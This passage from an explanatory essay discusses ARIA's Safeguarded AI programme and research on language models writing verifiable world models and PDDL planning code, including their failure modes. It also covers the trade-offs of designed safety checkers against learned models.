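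In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. General-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to proof tools that AI agents could use. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme later cancelled a planned second round of projects in physical settings and made cybersecurity its main application.

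Nora Ammann, who took over as director, writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers in time to matter had become "less likely". Partly for this reason, the programme now aims to make society more resilient by verifying important software. An American programme, HACMS, is a good precedent. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard.

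The stated reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so it doesn't show that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. But it moves the work to where designed semantics is strongest, because most of what a firewall deals with is inside computers, where people have already defined the objects precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even there, attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

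Some earlier projects in physical settings are continuing. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before building mathematical models of how medicines move. Builders learn what their models need to contain through slow work like this.

### World models that language models write

Language models might do much of this work. If they can write world models as code, developers could have explicit rules for many more subjects with far less effort. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that people can inspect and test such code and that it gives the same result every time, but that each new environment needs its own program.

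*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), from Google DeepMind, has a language model turn a game's rules and some sample play into a Python program, which an ordinary search program then uses to choose moves. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared this approach with asking a language model directly what would happen next. In one simulated environment, the results were:

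| How the planner predicted consequences | Score | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code, three steps ahead | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| the true rules, three steps ahead | 7.5 | under 0.01 seconds |
| no prediction, a simple rule of thumb | 5.0 | under 0.01 seconds |
| random actions | 3.8 | not reported |
| a language model's predictions, two steps ahead | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

Planning with the language model's predictions was worse than not planning. Some of its answers may have been misformatted rather than false, but the test didn't distinguish the two. The AI-written code did as well as the true rules in this test.

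The code can also describe physical movement. In *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), a language model proposes six programs for how objects move, a numerical method fits the constants in each, and the system keeps the program that best predicts held-out recordings. This raised the score on a block-pushing task from 12.8% to 92.3% without any physics code written by people.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for planning languages. The researchers gave a language model plain descriptions of planning problems, from which it had to work out the facts, preconditions and effects. It could run a syntax checker and a planner, and ask a second AI agent to criticise the resulting plan. The researchers then ran each plan in a simulator that the model had never had access to. The system succeeded on 89.6% of 106 problems, with plans of up to 557 steps. Earlier methods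 of writing PDDL succeeded on at most 45.3%, and asking the same model directly for a plan succeeded on 74.5%.

The failures matter more for safety. The planner failed to find a plan in only 2 of the 106 cases. In another 9, the PDDL was valid and the planner found a plan, but the plan didn't work in the simulator. In a domain about moving rings between pegs, for example, models often left out the rule that a robot can't lift a ring from underneath another. A plan that breaks this rule would still pass a plan validator, which checks plans against the same faulty PDDL file. Without the second agent, the number of these failures rose from 9 to 28. A few may come from a later step that translated plans for the simulator and made mistakes about 2% of the time. The main tests used DeepSeek v4 Flash. Weaker models did much worse, so stronger ones may well do better.

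*Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between code that runs and code that is right. Its team of AI agents wrote PDDL that passed the syntax checks for 93.1% of descriptions, but the F1 scores against the reference answers were only 63.7 for preconditions and 68.2 for effects. These scores exaggerate the errors somewhat, because there is often more than one correct way to describe an action. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, is also old by now.

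Testing the code against recorded examples catches many mistakes but may miss important ones. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) had a language model write the rules of Connect Four as code. The code predicted every test move correctly, and a search program using it beat the same language model 29 games to 1. As the title suggests, though, a model can pass such tests and still lose, because a random sample of moves can miss a rule that rarely applies but might decide the game.

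### Code that nobody has read

Suppose a language model writes the delivery firm a map with 40,000 entries, and one of the conditions on `drive` is `not restricted(R)`. The condition's formal meaning is as definite as if a person had written it, because the planning language still fixes what a precondition does. An engineer can also trace every use of the entry, which nobody can do for a direction in Version B. But the firm's instructions didn't cover restrictions. Nobody has decided whether `restricted` includes roads closed only to lorries, so there may be no fact about whether a particular value is a mistake.

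In Version A, the builder's intention in writing `bridge_closed` settled such questions. Here, an engineer has to work out a meaning from how the code uses the entry and where its values come from. Researchers do the same kind of work with a discovered representation, but the engineer's task is far easier because the code is exact. The firm can supply the missing intention by reading the entry and adopting a definition, which is roughly what experts do when they audit a model in the approach Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

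Meaningful names may not help a language model much. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) replaced facts such as `(at dog kitchen)` with strings such as `(p2 o1 o3)`, much as McDermott recommended. Language models sometimes wrote better planning programs with the meaningless names. The programs were also provably sound relative to the PDDL, so they would reliably follow any wrong rule it contained.

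Proofs that take less labour to write will change this situation considerably. People used to verify software by hand, and the labour grew so quickly with program size that hardly anyone did it. If AI agents can write the proofs, a firm could verify its whole planner. Nobody has to understand a proof to rely on it, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm every step. The kind of bug that Abdulaziz and Lammich found in an established validator would then become much rarer.

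Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to audit. If one AI system writes the map, the specification and the proof, the same error could run through all three. They would then agree, and the checker would accept them. Examining where specifications written independently by two systems differ would catch some of these errors, but not a flood that both specifications left out.

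### The price in capability

How much the firm loses by requiring designed modules depends on what they have to replace. If it has to use Version A for everything, it gives up whatever Version B learned that nobody put on the map. Hatfield-Dodds expects ordinary software to perform worse than machine learning at the things machine learning does best, and there is little reason to doubt this for perception.

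A designed checker takes much less work to build. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can be far simpler than a good way of acting in that world. The rules of chess fit on a page, for example, but nobody can write down how to play like a champion. If the firm's checker wrongly rejected 5% of Version B's routes and each rejection added 4 minutes, the average delay would be 12 seconds a trip.

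This arrangement also keeps Version B's response to floods. On the flooded morning, the network proposes the ring road, and the checker accepts it because it is a valid route. But if the firm had set the checker to accept only the fastest route on the map, the checker would reject the detour and send the van into the water. A designed module can therefore make a planner less safe if it enforces stricter rules than its world model can support.

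The cost is much higher where nobody can write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and what they do next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A strict rule would keep such a chatbot off the market, and developers elsewhere might release one anyway. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that developers will spread the expense of good specifications and tools over many systems, so that verifying each new one costs little. That would make the rule less expensive to follow, but the value of the products it prohibits would still be lost.

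Self-driving cars already combine trained neural networks, which handle much of the perception and prediction, with conventionally designed software. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how such a car might get a guarantee. It would follow a "rulebook" that ranks its rules, so that avoiding a collision could come before staying in lane, and a backup system would keep to a smaller set of rules outside the expected conditions. According to Dickson, formal verification in today's cars is useful for checking properties of the onboard models but doesn't provide strong guarantees about what happens on the road.

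Assurance specialists want more from a learned world model than good predictions. Zou, of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, distinguishes predicting what usually accompanies poor visibility from predicting what would happen if visibility got worse. For example, if dispatchers keep most vans in the depot on foggy days, the records will show few accidents in fog. A model trained on those records could predict accident numbers accurately and still be a poor guide to whether a van should drive into fog.

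Zou also wants the models used to build and run a system to agree with one another. The perception system, the planner, the simulator and the written safety case may each define an acceptable risk or an operating limit differently. If the simulator counts a road as closed only when a barrier blocks it, but the planner's rule also covers flooded roads, thousands of successful simulated trips would provide no evidence about floods. Engineers can make the designed parts share one definition of a closed road, but they still have to test whether the trained parts follow it.
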